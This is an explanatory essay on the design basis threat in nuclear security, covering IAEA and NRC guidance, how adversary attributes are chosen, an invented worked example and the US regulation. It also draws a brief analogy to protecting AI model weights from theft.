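# The design basis threat in nuclear security and what AI weight protection can learn from it

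## What is a design basis threat, and why do nuclear regulators use one?

A design basis threat is an official description of the attacker whom a nuclear site must be able to defeat. A government agency writes it, and the organisation that runs the site builds its fences, locks, alarms, guard force and computer defences to match. Much of the detail is secret, but the form is public. The description lists the attacker's properties, such as how many people take part, what tools and weapons they bring and whether an employee helps them.

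The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) added the concept to its security recommendations in their 1999 revision, according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). IAEA guidance does not bind governments, but most member countries draw on it for their own rules.

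The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) defines a design basis threat as the "attributes and characteristics of potential insider and/or external adversaries" who might attempt theft or sabotage, and "against which a physical protection system is designed and evaluated". The designer and the inspector therefore work from the same description. The NRC's glossary entry, *Design-basis threat (DBT)*, defines it more briefly by the "type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary" that a security system has to protect against.

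The IAEA uses "threat" to mean a person or group with the motivation, intention and capability to commit a malicious act. This person or group is usually hypothetical. A real one that attempts such an act is called an "adversary", though the IAEA acknowledges that writers do not always distinguish the two terms.

Regulators use a design basis threat because they have to decide, in the words of the NRC's *Threat Assessment*, "how much physical protection is enough". No site can be protected against every possible attacker, and if regulators required only "adequate" security, each site would decide for itself what that meant. Specifying an attacker gives every site the same standard. It also tells companies what the regulator expects of them, which is the purpose given in an older NRC entry, *Design-basis threat*. Attackers more capable than the specified one are "beyond the design basis",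 and the State has the main responsibility for stopping them.

### The engineering idea behind the name

Security planners took the phrase "design basis" from safety engineering. A plant's design basis is the set of conditions and events that its designers explicitly plan for, so that the plant can withstand them without exceeding its authorised limits. For example, engineers choose a severity of ground shaking for the site and design the reactor's shutdown systems to keep working during and after an earthquake of that size. A larger earthquake could still happen, but the designers are responsible for the result only up to the chosen severity.

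The 2011 accident at Fukushima showed what can happen when an event exceeds the design basis. The plant withstood the earthquake, but the tsunami came over a seawall designed for a smaller wave. Some critics have since argued that the tsunami in the design basis was wrong from the start. An inspection that compares a site with its design basis can find where the site falls short, but not whether the design basis was set too low.

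A design basis threat works much like a design basis earthquake, but for attackers. Each sets a level of severity that designers must protect against but need not exceed. For natural events, site evaluators can help set that level using the annual probability that an event of a given kind will cause unacceptable harm. This is harder for attacks. The IAEA warns in its glossary that likelihoods in security are "very unlikely to be quantifiable", since they usually depend on people's decisions rather than random processes. A State therefore has to set the threat level using intelligence and its judgement about how cautious to be.

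Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can also find out what a site has prepared for and plan around it. If a gang knew that a site had prepared for five people, it would have a reason to send eight. The IAEA therefore advises governments to protect a design basis threat as sensitive information, and the NRC keeps most of its threat analysis out of public view.

### Two acts and three parties

The attacker in a design basis threat aims at either unauthorized removal or sabotage. Unauthorized removal is the theft or other unlawful taking of nuclear material. Sabotage is a deliberate act against a facility or its material that could endanger people or the environment through radiation. A thief has to reach the material and then escape with it, so guards have a second chance to stop the theft at the exit. A saboteur doesn't have to escape, and sometimes doesn't have to enter the site, because the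 IAEA counts drones, missiles and attacks on computer systems among the possible means of sabotage.

Either act may involve an insider, someone with authorised access who could commit the act or help others commit it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, reports in *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) that insiders played some part in nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. One of its examples is the Belgian reactor Doel-4, which was sabotaged in 2014 by an insider whom investigators never identified.

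The State, the regulator and the operator each have a role in protection. The State holds overall responsibility, decides which of its agencies does what, and supervises them. The regulator, which the IAEA calls the "regulatory body", turns the State's view of the threat into obligations and checks whether sites meet them. The operator is the organisation that runs the facility and must protect it. In the United States, a licensed operator is called a licensee. The IAEA also wants operators to report threats particular to their site and, where the law provides for it, to tell the regulator what a proposed requirement would cost and how it would affect operations and safety.

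The IAEA's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, describes how a country turns information about possible attackers into protection at particular sites. Intelligence services, police, the military, the regulator and other agencies first pool what they know, discard what is not credible, and write down the motives, intentions and capabilities of the remaining attackers. This threat assessment covers the whole country. The responsible agency uses it to write a threat statement, a shorter description of the attackers against whom particular sites or materials need protection. A design basis threat is one kind of threat statement. The operator or the regulator, depending on the style of regulation, then works out how such attackers might attack a given site, and the operator puts in place the barriers, sensors, guards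 and procedures needed to defeat them. The agencies review the assessment and the statement at intervals and revise them when the evidence has changed.

### Why a label is not enough

A threat statement can describe an attacker by actor category or by attributes. An actor category is a label for who the attacker is, such as criminal, terrorist or foreign intelligence service. An attribute is a single property, such as a number of people, a kind of tool, a skill or a source of money. The IAEA permits labels for ease of reference, but states in paragraph 6.15 of the guide that adversary types "should be defined by their specific attributes and characteristics".

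Suppose a regulator tells the operator of a small store for radioactive material only to defend it against criminals. That could mean two scrap-metal thieves with a crowbar or a gang with rifles and a stolen lorry. The operator cannot tell how strong the door should be, because a door that resists a crowbar for half an hour may resist a power saw for two minutes. Tests of the finished store would be inconclusive too. If a mock gang breaks in, the operator can object that real criminals would not have been so well equipped, and if the guards stop the gang, an inspector can object that real criminals might have brought more people. Neither dispute can be settled because nobody has specified which criminals the store must withstand.

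In an invented example, the regulator instead specifies four unarmed people with one van and battery-powered cutting tools who want to steal the material. A maintenance worker is willing to describe the layout and leave a door unlocked for them, but not to use violence. Each of these details affects the design.

- The tools give the designer something to measure the door against. If people with such tools need nine minutes to cut through it, and guards arrive six minutes after an alarm, the site has three minutes in hand, provided that the alarm sounds when the cutting starts.
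- The group size bears on how many guards have to come.
- The maintenance worker makes the nine minutes worthless if the unlocked door is the one to the store. The operator might therefore adopt a two-person rule, under which nobody opens that door without a second authorised and knowledgeable person present.

The test is now easy to specify too. Four testers take the listed tools, an employee plays the helper, and the site fails if they leave with a dummy container. Nuclear security staff call a mock attack on a site's guards a force-on-force exercise. The definition in *A State's Physical Protection Regime*, a workshop text on the IAEA recommendations, requires the simulated attack to be consistent with the threat or the design basis threat. If a site is told only to resist "criminals", the organisers of an exercise don't know how many attackers to simulate or what tools to give them.

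The model design basis threat at the back of the IAEA guide goes further than paragraph 6.15 requires. It contains no actor categories. Its two columns are headed "armed" and "unarmed", and the agency fills in each row with a number, a kind of tool, or a yes or no. Leaving out actor categories makes sense, since a wall performs the same against a political extremist and a thief who have the same saw.

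Labels are still useful earlier in the process, when analysts sort their information. If analysts know that a group is ideological, they may expect its members to be willing to die, or to want to do damage and have no interest in selling anything. The finished statement, though, has to list those expectations as separate attributes, as the IAEA's model does with its row for willingness to die. Labels also hide changes in the threat. The phrase "terrorists and criminals" would be the same in documents written before and after drones became cheap, but anyone checking an older list with a line for means of access would see that drones were missing.

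### Two ways to regulate

Regulators can use a threat statement in two main ways. Performance-based regulation sets the result an operator must achieve against a stated threat and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. Prescriptive regulation lists the security measures the operator must install. The two approaches use different kinds of threat statement.

Under performance-based rules, the regulator gives the design basis threat to the operator, and together they work out credible attack scenarios for that site. The operator designs protection that would defeat those attacks and describes it in a security plan. Before the site may run, the regulator judges whether the plan would work.

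Under prescriptive rules, the regulator does most of this analysis itself, once, for a whole class of sites. It starts from a representative threat statement, a less detailed description of the attacker. Agencies develop this statement in much the same way as a design basis threat, but with less rigour at each step and without tailoring it to any one facility. The regulator imagines the attacks, chooses measures that should stop them, and requires operators to adopt those measures. For example, it might require two locked doors and an alarm that rings at a police station. The operator complies without seeing the threat information, and an inspector can confirm that the doors and alarm are there without assessing which attackers they would stop.

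The IAEA expects the performance-based method to let operators spend money on the threats that matter at their own site and allow for its unusual features, and to give the regulator greater assurance that the protection is sufficient. The agency bases this on reasoning about the two methods, without data that compare them. It acknowledges that the performance-based method requires more money and expertise from both the regulator and the operator. A hospital with a single irradiator is unlikely to employ anyone who can model an armed raid, so a clear list of measures may well protect it better, even though the list was written without knowledge of that particular building.

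The IAEA's advice on which method to use depends on the possible consequences of theft or sabotage. Governments should consider a design basis threat for the theft of Category I nuclear material, the most strictly protected class, which covers weapon-usable material in quantity, and for sabotage that could cause high radiological consequences. Where the possible consequences are less serious, a representative threat statement with prescriptive rules will often be enough. Many countries have both sorts of site, and a government may combine the methods. The same kind of object can fall under either method. For example, the IAEA describes a regulator who writes fixed rules for all of the most dangerous sealed radioactive sources, and an operator who uses a design basis threat to protect one specific source of that class.

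The IAEA recommends considering a design basis threat even for lower-consequence material when there is a known intention to attack, when a highly capable group has unknown intentions, or when the threat assessment rests on too little data or on sources that the analysts do not trust enough. The IAEA presumably includes the last case because a State that knows little about its attackers has more need of a cautious assumption that it can write down and test against, rather than the vaguer statement that thin evidence would seem to call for.

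Like nuclear material, AI model weights might attract a determined thief, and their owner could never protect them against everybody. Weights are the learned numbers of a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model. Before anyone can judge whether a company's protection is enough, the company has to decide whether it is defending against a curious employee, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, and specify exactly what each could do.

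## Which attributes describe the adversary, and how are their values chosen?

The IAEA's 2021 guide lists twenty attributes that a State can use to describe an attacker (paragraph 5.19). It says analysts should consider each one for every threat they identify, though they will often lack data on some. The guide also sets out five tasks for choosing the values, which lead from the national threat assessment to a design basis threat. The tasks cover what officials should consider and in what order, but include no formula, so two careful governments with the same evidence could arrive at different values.

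### The twenty attributes

This way of describing attackers grew out of research on other crimes. Few people had ever attacked a nuclear site, so American researchers in the 1970s studied incidents that resembled such an attack. The RAND report *Attributes of Potential Criminal Adversaries of U.S. Nuclear Programs* (DeLeon, Jenkins and colleagues, 1978) compared commando raids, industrial sabotage, symbolic bombings and other incidents. It looked for common features in the attackers' aims, planning skills, resources, transport and time needed. Mullen's *Generic Adversary Characteristics and the Potential Threat to Licensed Nuclear Activities* describes a similar study by the NRC, which drew on more than 650 articles, books, reports and memoranda and on interviews with experts.

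The IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009) listed fifteen attributes. The 2021 guide that replaced it adds persistence, planning skills, demonstrated capabilities, likely modes of access, and influence over operations or staff. The twenty attributes fall roughly into six groups: will, force, skill, knowledge, money and support, and inside help.

An adversary's will covers motivation, intentions, persistence and dedication. Motivation may be political, financial, ideological or personal, and personal motives include a grudge or coercion by someone else. Intentions are what the attacker means to do, such as sabotage a facility or steal material or sensitive information. Persistence matters because some attackers plan in stages over a long period. Dedication covers aversion to risk and readiness to die. An early alarm may drive off a thief who hopes to live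 to spend the money, but guards have to physically stop someone who expects to die. In the NRC study, physical danger somewhat deterred every type of adversary except the psychotic.

Force covers the size of the group, its weapons, explosives, tools and transport, and its likely ways of reaching the target. The IAEA wants the head count to include the people who coordinate and support an attack as well as those who carry it out. A design basis threat that sets the group at ten people should therefore specify how many of them enter the site.

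Skill includes the ability to plan a diversion or to coordinate several small teams at once. It also includes practical experience, such as engineering or military training, and computer skills, such as knowledge of industrial control systems or the ability to hide where an attack came from. Skill also covers tactics, among which *Threat Characterization*, a training module from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, distinguishes deceit (using false authorisation or identification), stealth (avoiding detection) and force (openly trying to overcome the security system). Demonstrated capabilities are what the adversary has already done, and serve as evidence for the other attributes.

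Knowledge of the target covers the site's layout, procedures and security measures, possible entry points for a cyberattack, and how the site buys equipment. Money and support cover the amount and source of the group's funding, how the group gets access to it, and whether local sympathisers or other organisations would help. A sympathiser near the site might give the group somewhere to store vehicles and watch shift changes.

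Inside help is the attribute that needs the most explanation. According to the IAEA's 2020 guide on insider threats, insiders have the advantages of access, authority and knowledge, and may need only some of them. For example, a headquarters manager with little physical access to a facility could still issue a counterfeit delivery order. A passive insider only supplies information. An active, non-violent insider may open doors or ignore alarms, and might risk detection but would probably stop if they seemed likely to be identified. An active, violent insider is also willing to use force against staff. An unwitting insider helps an attacker without knowing it, perhaps by clicking on a malicious link.

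These distinctions affect which measures work. A system that records who opened each door should discourage a non-violent insider but would do little to stop a violent one. According to the Oak Ridge module, calculations of detection and delay also matter less against insiders, who can choose the best moment to act and may handle the target in their normal work.

The number of insiders also matters. In a second NRC study, Mullen and colleagues examined 112 insider thefts at organisations such as banks, casinos and drug firms, whose safeguards resembled those at nuclear sites. One insider acted alone in 70% of the cases, two took part in 10%, and three or more in 20%. A two-person rule assumes that the second person is honest, so about 30% of these thefts involved enough insiders to get round one. The figures are more than forty years old and come from other industries, but they are a reason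 to specify the number of insiders in a design basis threat.

Mullen also warned security planners against preparing for a fixed number of attackers, because motivation and dedication seemed to affect success at least as much as group size. The NRC study found that an overt armed assault was one of the least likely methods of attack. Even highly dedicated terrorists usually preferred to get inside before showing their weapons. A description that listed only the number of attackers and their weapons would therefore leave out much of what helps attackers succeed.

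### The model table

The IAEA's model table sets out the list in 21 rows, with columns for armed and unarmed adversaries. The first two rows cover whether the adversary intends theft, sabotage or both. An agency may add how much material a thief would take, whether they would take it all at once or in small amounts over time, and how serious the radiological consequences of sabotage would be.

Five rows then cover attributes common to physical and computer attacks: the number of people, level of funding, insider support, tactics and planning skills. Eight physical rows cover willingness to kill, willingness to die, pathway, weapons, explosives, tools, technical skills and the insider's role. Six cyber rows cover software, expertise, hardware, influence over the supply chain, persistence and the insider's role. The insider's role appears in both groups because insiders differ in what they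 can access or control. For example, a guard may be able to let someone through a gate, while a system administrator may be able to switch off the camera above it.

The armed column also has a cyber block, which allows for what the IAEA calls a blended attack. Such an attack combines a physical attack with one on computers. The IAEA's example is a group of armed intruders carrying electronically falsified passes.

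The model table is less detailed than paragraph 5.19: it has no row for motivation, local support or the number of insiders, and it records funding only as "low" or "high". The IAEA presents the table as an example, so an agency can add rows. A row for the number of insiders would be sensible, because many of the thefts in the NRC study involved more than one insider.

### Screening the threat assessment

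An agency cannot copy its threat assessment into the table, because the assessment describes many adversaries whose characteristics conflict. In *Adversary Threat Environment and its Impact on Nuclear Security*, a poster from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Thompson, Ek and Pelletier argue that a designer who has only the assessment must assume a "randomly imagined composite adversary". Each designer would imagine a different one, so in the five tasks the State combines the characteristics once for everyone.

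Officials first screen the assessment. They identify the targets where a malicious act could have radiological consequences that the State considers unacceptable, then ask whether each adversary is capable of causing those consequences and whether it has the motivation or intention to do so. They may drop an adversary that fails either test. In its 2009 guide, the IAEA expected the capability test to remove only the weakest adversaries, such as vandals who could paint slogans on a fence but get no further.

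The IAEA advises more caution when a highly capable group seems to lack a motive. Before ruling out such a group, officials should ask whether its perceived motivation fits the consequences of an attack and whether the data on its motives are reliable enough. Motives are harder to observe than weapons and can change faster.

At this stage, officials must ignore the site's existing defences. They cannot leave a group of thieves out of the design basis threat because the current fence would stop them. The IAEA explains why in a footnote. If the thieves are left out, nothing in the design basis threat requires the fence, and the operator might later remove it to save money. The thieves could then get in, even though every official had followed the procedure. Ignoring existing defences is deliberately conservative, and it also keeps the description independent of any one site, since other sites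 may not have a fence.

Officials must also document the reasons for every exclusion. If new information undermines a reason, the agency should consider that adversary again. Suppose an agency drops the vandals because they have no cutting equipment, and two years later the police find cutting equipment in a member's garage. With a written record, an official can see that the reason no longer holds. Without one, the agency would have to notice that a group was missing from the design basis threat and then guess why. The IAEA noted in 2009 that the record is itself sensitive. A group that read it would learn that the State had stopped planning for that group.

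An invented country illustrates the tasks. It has one site that stores weapon-usable nuclear material, and its threat assessment describes three groups.

- The thieves rob warehouses, sell what they take, bribe employees to let them in and leave if an alarm sounds.
- The militants have attacked police posts and want to cause panic.
- The hackers break into companies' computers, often through suppliers, and publish embarrassing documents. They have also sold their software to criminals.

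One official proposes to drop the hackers because the site's control computers have no connection to the internet. The agency refuses because that isolation is an existing defence, which the operator could change. Another official says the thieves have never shown any interest in nuclear material. The agency keeps them too, because they steal whatever they can sell and someone might offer to buy the material. It also records that the hackers have shown no wish to harm anyone with radiation, but keeps them on the list because their customers might want to.

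### Combining the groups

In the second task, collating the attributes, the agency assigns the remaining adversaries to types and describes each type by its attributes. A third rule applies here: the result must be a combination that could realistically occur in one adversary, not a collection of the most extreme characteristics of several. The IAEA's 2009 guide explains that adding up the worst characteristics may produce an unrealistic adversary, and that some of them may even be "mutually incompatible".

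The table below gives the three invented groups' values for eight attributes. The last column takes the most extreme value in each row.

| Attribute | Thieves | Militants | Hackers | Most extreme value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 5 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Weapons | None | Semi-automatic | None | Semi-automatic |
| Willing to die | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Funding | High | Low | Low | High |
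| Tools | Power tools | Hand tools | None | Power tools |
| Inside help | Active, non-violent | None | None | Active, non-violent |
| Software | Standard | Standard | Own malware | Own malware |
| Influence over suppliers | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The last column describes twelve well-funded people with semi-automatic weapons who are ready to die, have bribed an employee and write their own malware. No group in the assessment resembles them. The thieves and the hackers each match the column in three of its eight rows, and the militants match it in two.

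Some of the combinations also make little sense. The twelve are people who work at keyboards and have never broken into a building. The thieves want to be rich, so they have no reason to die in the attempt. The employee they bribed agreed to leave a door unlocked, and might well refuse to help people who intended to shoot colleagues.

Designing for this composite would be expensive. If the operator plans two guards on duty for every attacker, it would need 24 guards for the composite, compared with 14 for the seven militants. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five employees, so the ten extra posts would require about fifty more staff to defend against attackers nobody expects.

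The composite adversary is not reliably cautious, because some attributes, such as tactics, have no most extreme value. A site with many guards facing outwards may be well prepared for an assault and still miss an employee who carries material out at the end of a shift. The IAEA's model has separate columns for armed and unarmed adversaries, which makes it easier to describe both a stealthy thief and a violent attacker.

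The NRC's *Generic adversary characteristics*, which summarizes the study Mullen described, gives some early evidence for the rule. None of the adversary types it examined "exhibits strength in every characteristic". A group might be dedicated but poorly funded, or skilled but unwilling to take physical risks.

In the example, the agency describes two credible types. The armed type is based on the militants. They have used only hand tools so far, but the agency adds power tools because any hardware shop sells them. It can do this because the IAEA asks States to consider credible capabilities even if nobody has demonstrated them. The agency also thinks the militants might have a sympathiser on the staff who would describe the layout, so it adds a passive insider. It does not give the armed type the thieves' money or the hackers' malware.

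The unarmed type is based on the thieves. It has their five people, their funding and their bribed employee, plus malware that they could buy from the hackers. The hackers' twelve people are not added to the five, because the thieves would be buying the malware, not recruiting its makers. The characteristics combined in each type must be able to plausibly occur together, but they need not have done so already.

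NRC staff reasoned similarly when they revised the US design basis threat for power plants in 2003, considering how raising one value would affect the rest of the description. According to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, they chose a number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells worldwide. They rejected a larger number because a larger cell would be more likely to attract the authorities' attention before it could attack. They also limited the weight each attacker would carry, since people loaded with equipment move more slowly.

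### Adjusting, tailoring and finalising

The third task is to adjust the values for policy. The IAEA calls for caution here, which it terms conservatism, for three reasons: the data may be uncertain, the threat may grow while the security system stays the same, and there may be threats about which the State has little or no intelligence. On the second reason, Thompson and colleagues observe that a security system may last ten to twenty years, while a threat can change within a few months.

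Cost is usually a reason to set these values lower. The IAEA suggests that a State weigh a facility's benefit to society, the harm a successful attack would do, and the cost of reducing the risk. The State may also compare that cost with what it spends on protecting other dangerous things, such as explosives, chemicals and biological agents. If an attack on a chemical plant would do as much harm as one on a small reactor, the State has little reason to spend far more on protecting the reactor.

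The other policy factors include public confidence, the confidence of neighbouring countries, and how the State divides responsibility between itself and operators. The IAEA expects these factors and conservatism to raise the assumed capabilities, and cost–benefit considerations to lower them. It adds that a State may want to plan for a stronger adversary at a new facility than the current assessment indicates, because upgrades may cost more once the facility is running.

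In the example, the agency starts with seven armed attackers. It then proposes nine, because most of its information about the militants comes from one informant and the site will operate for another twenty years. The operator replies that nine attackers would require 18 guards on duty, and its guardhouse has room for 16. A second building would cost more than the site's annual security budget. The agency settles on eight, and the State takes the main responsibility for any larger attack.

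The fourth task is to tailor the values to the facility. Officials consider its location, design, working practices and any local threats. For material in transport, they consider the route and the type of vehicle. The invented site is far from any river, so the agency leaves water out of the attackers' possible pathways, but it includes rail because a siding runs up to the fence. The operator will replace its alarm computers next year, so the agency assumes that the thieves, who could pay the hackers for help, might be able to interfere with the new computers before delivery.

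The last task is to finalise the statement. The agency asks other authorities and affected parties for comments, but the State's designated authority makes the final decision and is responsible for the content. The finished statement for the invented site follows the IAEA's model.

| Attribute | Armed | Unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Action** | | |
| Theft | No | Yes |
| Sabotage | Yes | No |
| **Common** | | |
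| Number | 8 | 5 |
| Funding | Low | High |
| Insider support | Passive, non-violent | Active, non-violent |
| Tactics | Force | Stealth |
| Planning skills | Knows the layout; can attack in smaller groups | Knows the layout; can plan a diversion |
| **Physical** | | |
| Willing to kill | Yes | No |
| Willing to die | Yes | No |
| Pathway | Road, rail | Road, rail |
| Weapons | Semi-automatic | Not applicable |
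| Explosives | None | Not applicable |
| Tools | Hand and power tools | Power tools and tools on site |
| Technical skills | Disabling communications lines | Operating facility equipment |
| Insider's role | Holds a site pass | Maintains equipment |
| **Cyber** | | |
| Software | Standard | Bought malware |
| Expertise | Using commercial tools | Social engineering; knows the site's IT |
| Hardware | Mobile phones | Computers; connection to cables |
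| Influence over supply chain | No | Yes |
| Persistence | Single attempt | Long term |
| Insider's role | None | Normal user |

Neither adversary is worse on every attribute. The eight armed attackers determine how many guards the operator needs, while the five thieves determine how carefully it must control keys, maintenance work and deliveries. The entry for on-site tools matters more than it may seem, because in 87% of the insider thefts Mullen described, the equipment needed for the crime was already on site.

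### Is the number political?

A sceptic could object that the figure of eight is political, because the evidence pointed to seven, caution suggested nine, and the agency chose the number that fitted the guardhouse. Officials had to ignore the operator's existing defences during screening, but those defences then influenced the number through cost. On this view, calling a design basis threat a description of the attacker is misleading, because it describes what a country is willing to pay for.

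The IAEA's account partly supports the objection. In 2009 the IAEA listed four "political factors" among the reasons for adjusting the values: public confidence, the facility's contribution to public welfare, the confidence of neighbouring countries and the threats in those countries. The IAEA's 2021 guide keeps all four but calls them "other policy factors". Threats in neighbouring countries are arguably evidence about attackers, since a group there might cross the border. The other three factors concern what the public and other governments will accept, not how many people might attack.

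The objection is weaker because there is no purely factual number to use instead. No one can work out from the evidence alone how much protection is worth paying for, just as engineers cannot work out from a record of past earthquakes how rare an earthquake must be before they may leave it out of their plans. Someone has to make that choice, and a government is better placed to make it than an operator that would bear the cost. The important question is whether policy replaces the evidence or only adjusts it.

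The order of the tasks gives some protection, because officials collate the evidence before they consider policy. The 2009 guide went further by telling the responsible authority to maintain a technical basis for the design basis threat, and it said that concern about costs should not lead to understating the threat. If a State could not afford to have operators counter a certain attacker, it could make its own forces responsible for doing so. The 2021 guide keeps this division of responsibility but omits both instructions. That is a loss, because cost is the only factor it describes as likely to lower the values.

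The US revision of 2003 shows that policy can affect some attributes much more than others. In 1999, the NRC's threat assessment staff had begun developing criteria for deciding which capabilities to recommend. These included what kind of group had used a capability, whether it had done so in a stable country or in a civil war, how often, and against how well protected a target. According to the GAO, the commissioners who head the agency accepted the staff's number of attackers but removed two weapons that the staff had concluded terrorists could plausibly use against an American plant, and reduced the weight that each attacker could carry.

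The commissioners based these changes on what a private guard force could reasonably defend against. The GAO accepted this as a proper consideration, but found that they had no explicit criteria for deciding what was reasonable. They had not said, for instance, whether the cost to a plant should count. The GAO also found that the way the staff consulted the industry made it look as if the industry had influenced the staff's recommendations.

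The US Department of Energy, which has its own design basis threats, told the GAO that it had used intelligence similar to the NRC's to set the number of attackers. Yet its design basis threat for comparable facilities included several weapons that the NRC's left out. Differences in policy probably explain much of the gap, but outsiders cannot judge its size because the public version of the audit does not give the figures or name the weapons.

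The GAO recommended that the NRC adopt explicit criteria, including the factors the commissioners would consider and how they would weigh them. NRC officials objected that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, and argued that the voting records already explained the decisions. Discretion has some value when weapons appear that the criteria don't cover. But the commission's summary of its changes gave no reason for excluding the two weapons, and the commissioners' individual comments gave different reasons. A later commission would struggle to tell from that record whether the reasons still applied.

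A simple remedy would be to have officials give written reasons for policy adjustments, as they do under the 2021 guide when they drop an adversary. That guide has no such requirement for lowering a value, and the 2009 guide covered only the documentation of assumptions and decisions in general. In the invented country, the agency could record that the evidence supported seven attackers, that it added two because its information was limited, and that it removed one because of the cost of a guardhouse. When the operator next rebuilds the guardhouse, the agency would know that its reason for removing one attacker no longer applied.

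## How do national regulators write the threat down?

The invented agency put its number of attackers, eight, in the same table as everything else. A real agency also has to decide which parts of such a table to make public. The NRC lists the kinds of capability attackers have in a public regulation and keeps the quantities in protected documents. Britain and Germany publish less.

### The American rule, clause by clause

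The US rule is section 73.1(a) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Purpose and scope*. It contains two design basis threats, one for radiological sabotage and one for theft or diversion of weapon-usable material. Both start by describing the same outside attack, which may be a violent assault, an attack by stealth or a deception, and may include diversionary actions.

The attackers can operate in any of four modes: one group through one entry point, several groups through several entry points, a mixture of groups and individuals, or individuals who each use a different entry point. If the undisclosed number of attackers were the invented figure of eight, the guards would have to be able to stop eight people at one gate, four at each of two gates, or eight people in eight places. The NRC noted in its explanation of the 2007 version of the rule that splitting up does not always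 help the attackers. In an exercise, the mock attackers study the site's defences and choose the mode that suits them.

Five lettered clauses then describe what these attackers have.

- **People.** They are well trained, including in military skills, and are "willing to kill or be killed". They know enough to find the equipment or locations that matter.
- **Inside assistance.** The help may be active, passive or both, and an active insider may join in the violence. The clause sets no limit on the number of insiders.
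- **Weapons.** The attackers have suitable weapons, "including" hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy. Until 2007 the phrase was "up to and including", which made the automatic weapon a ceiling. It is now only an example.
- **Hand-carried equipment.** This covers explosives and incapacitating agents. The NRC requires armed responders to have gas masks because of the second item.
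- **Vehicles.** The attackers may use land and water vehicles to bring themselves and their equipment to the site.

One commenter on the 2007 rule wanted the insider clause to cover first responders and National Guard troops. The NRC refused because these people do not work for the licensee and cannot enter the protected area without an escort. It would treat an attacker who had infiltrated a responding police force as part of the external attack.

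The remaining four clauses are much shorter. One is just "An internal threat". Since inside assistance already has its own clause, this one presumably covers an employee who acts without any outside group. Two more cover vehicle bombs, one on land and one on water. Either "may be coordinated with an external assault", so a site has to plan for a bomb and a raid together. Aircraft are absent because the NRC considers stopping them a job for the armed forces and other federal agencies.

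The last clause, "A cyber attack", is all the public text provides on the subject, while the IAEA's model table has six rows on cyber threats. A separate section of the American rules requires power plants to protect their computers against any cyberattack that falls within the design basis threat. It refers back to section 73.1 for what that covers, but those three words are all that section has on cyberattacks.

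The public text does not give the number of attackers or insiders, or the size of a bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) removed the older phrases "several persons" and "a small group" because they were too subjective to clarify anything. However, the current rules publicly require at least ten armed responders at a power plant. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed by the NRC, would delete that minimum but leave the wording of the threat unchanged.

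### Adversary characteristics documents

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts the quantities in adversary characteristics documents, which give details such as specific weapons and ammunition. The agency bases these documents largely on intelligence and treats them as guidance, while the public rule is legally binding on licensees. Each licensee applies the threat to its own site in security, contingency and training plans, which the agency reviews and approves, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*.

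Because the details are in protected documents, the NRC can update the threat without amending the regulation, provided that the changes stay within the scope of the public wording. That scope is wide, since the wording gives no number of attackers and no upper limit on weapons. If the protected number were eight and a threat review persuaded the NRC to make it ten, the NRC could tell the licensees without publishing a proposal or inviting comments. It could lower the number in the same way.

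Only cleared people who need the documents for their work may read them. Some of the content is classified. The rest is Safeguards Information, a category for unclassified details that could help someone sabotage a site or steal from it. The legal definitions, which FindLaw reproduces, require readers of Safeguards Information to pass a background check, including an FBI criminal history search, and to have a "need to know".

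That second test works differently in legal hearings. The originator of the information decides whether a party needs it to argue a specific point, and the party must have the skill or training to use it. If the two disagree, the presiding officer decides. A citizens' group that opposes a plant's licence could therefore see some protected material through a qualified expert. It would still struggle to argue that the national design basis threat is too weak, because the NRC's procedures generally bar parties from challenging a regulation in a hearing about one site.

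### Theft, sabotage and the formula quantity

The sabotage and theft versions have almost identical wording. The only substantive difference is in the vehicle clause, where the sabotage version has vehicles bringing attackers "to the proximity of vital areas" (areas with equipment whose failure could expose the public to radiation) and the theft version omits that destination. The theft version also doesn't cover how the thieves would get away, how much they would take or whether they would take it gradually, all of which the IAEA suggests an agency consider.

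The two versions apply to different places. Power reactors have to defend against sabotage. Category I fuel plants, which handle weapon-usable material in quantity, have to defend against both sabotage and theft. The legal test for Category I is the "formula quantity", which means 5,000 grams or more by this calculation:

grams = U-235 + 2.5 × (U-233 + plutonium)

U-235 counts only in uranium enriched to 20% or more. Plutonium and U-233 count two and a half times as much per gram, so 2,000 grams of plutonium alone would be enough.

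Suppose a store holds 3,000 grams of U-235 in highly enriched uranium and 900 grams of plutonium. The plutonium counts as 2.5 × 900 = 2,250 grams, so the total is 5,250 and the store holds a formula quantity, although neither material would reach the threshold alone. If the operator sent 150 grams of the plutonium elsewhere, the total would fall to 4,875 and the store would drop to Category II, where the theft version no longer applies. Moving the plutonium to a building next door would not lower the total, because the NRC adds together the material at sites it considers close enough to each other.

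The 20% line creates a larger gap. A plant could hold a tonne of uranium enriched to 19%, containing 190 kilograms of U-235, and none of it would count towards a formula quantity. Some designs for small reactors use fuel enriched to between 5% and 20%. The 2026 proposal would tighten the rules for Category II material, which includes the upper part of that range. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) approves of this change but is otherwise hostile to the proposal.

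Some licensees are exempt from particular clauses. Those under sections 73.50 and 73.60 (the latter covers research reactors), and those under section 73.20 other than the fuel plants, need not plan for either kind of vehicle bomb. They are also exempt from the vehicle clause in the sabotage version, but not in the theft version. The regulation gives no reason for the difference, but it is probably that a thief needs a vehicle to carry the material away, while a saboteur could do harm without one. Reactor operators who store spent fuel under a general licence are exempt only from planning for the waterborne bomb.

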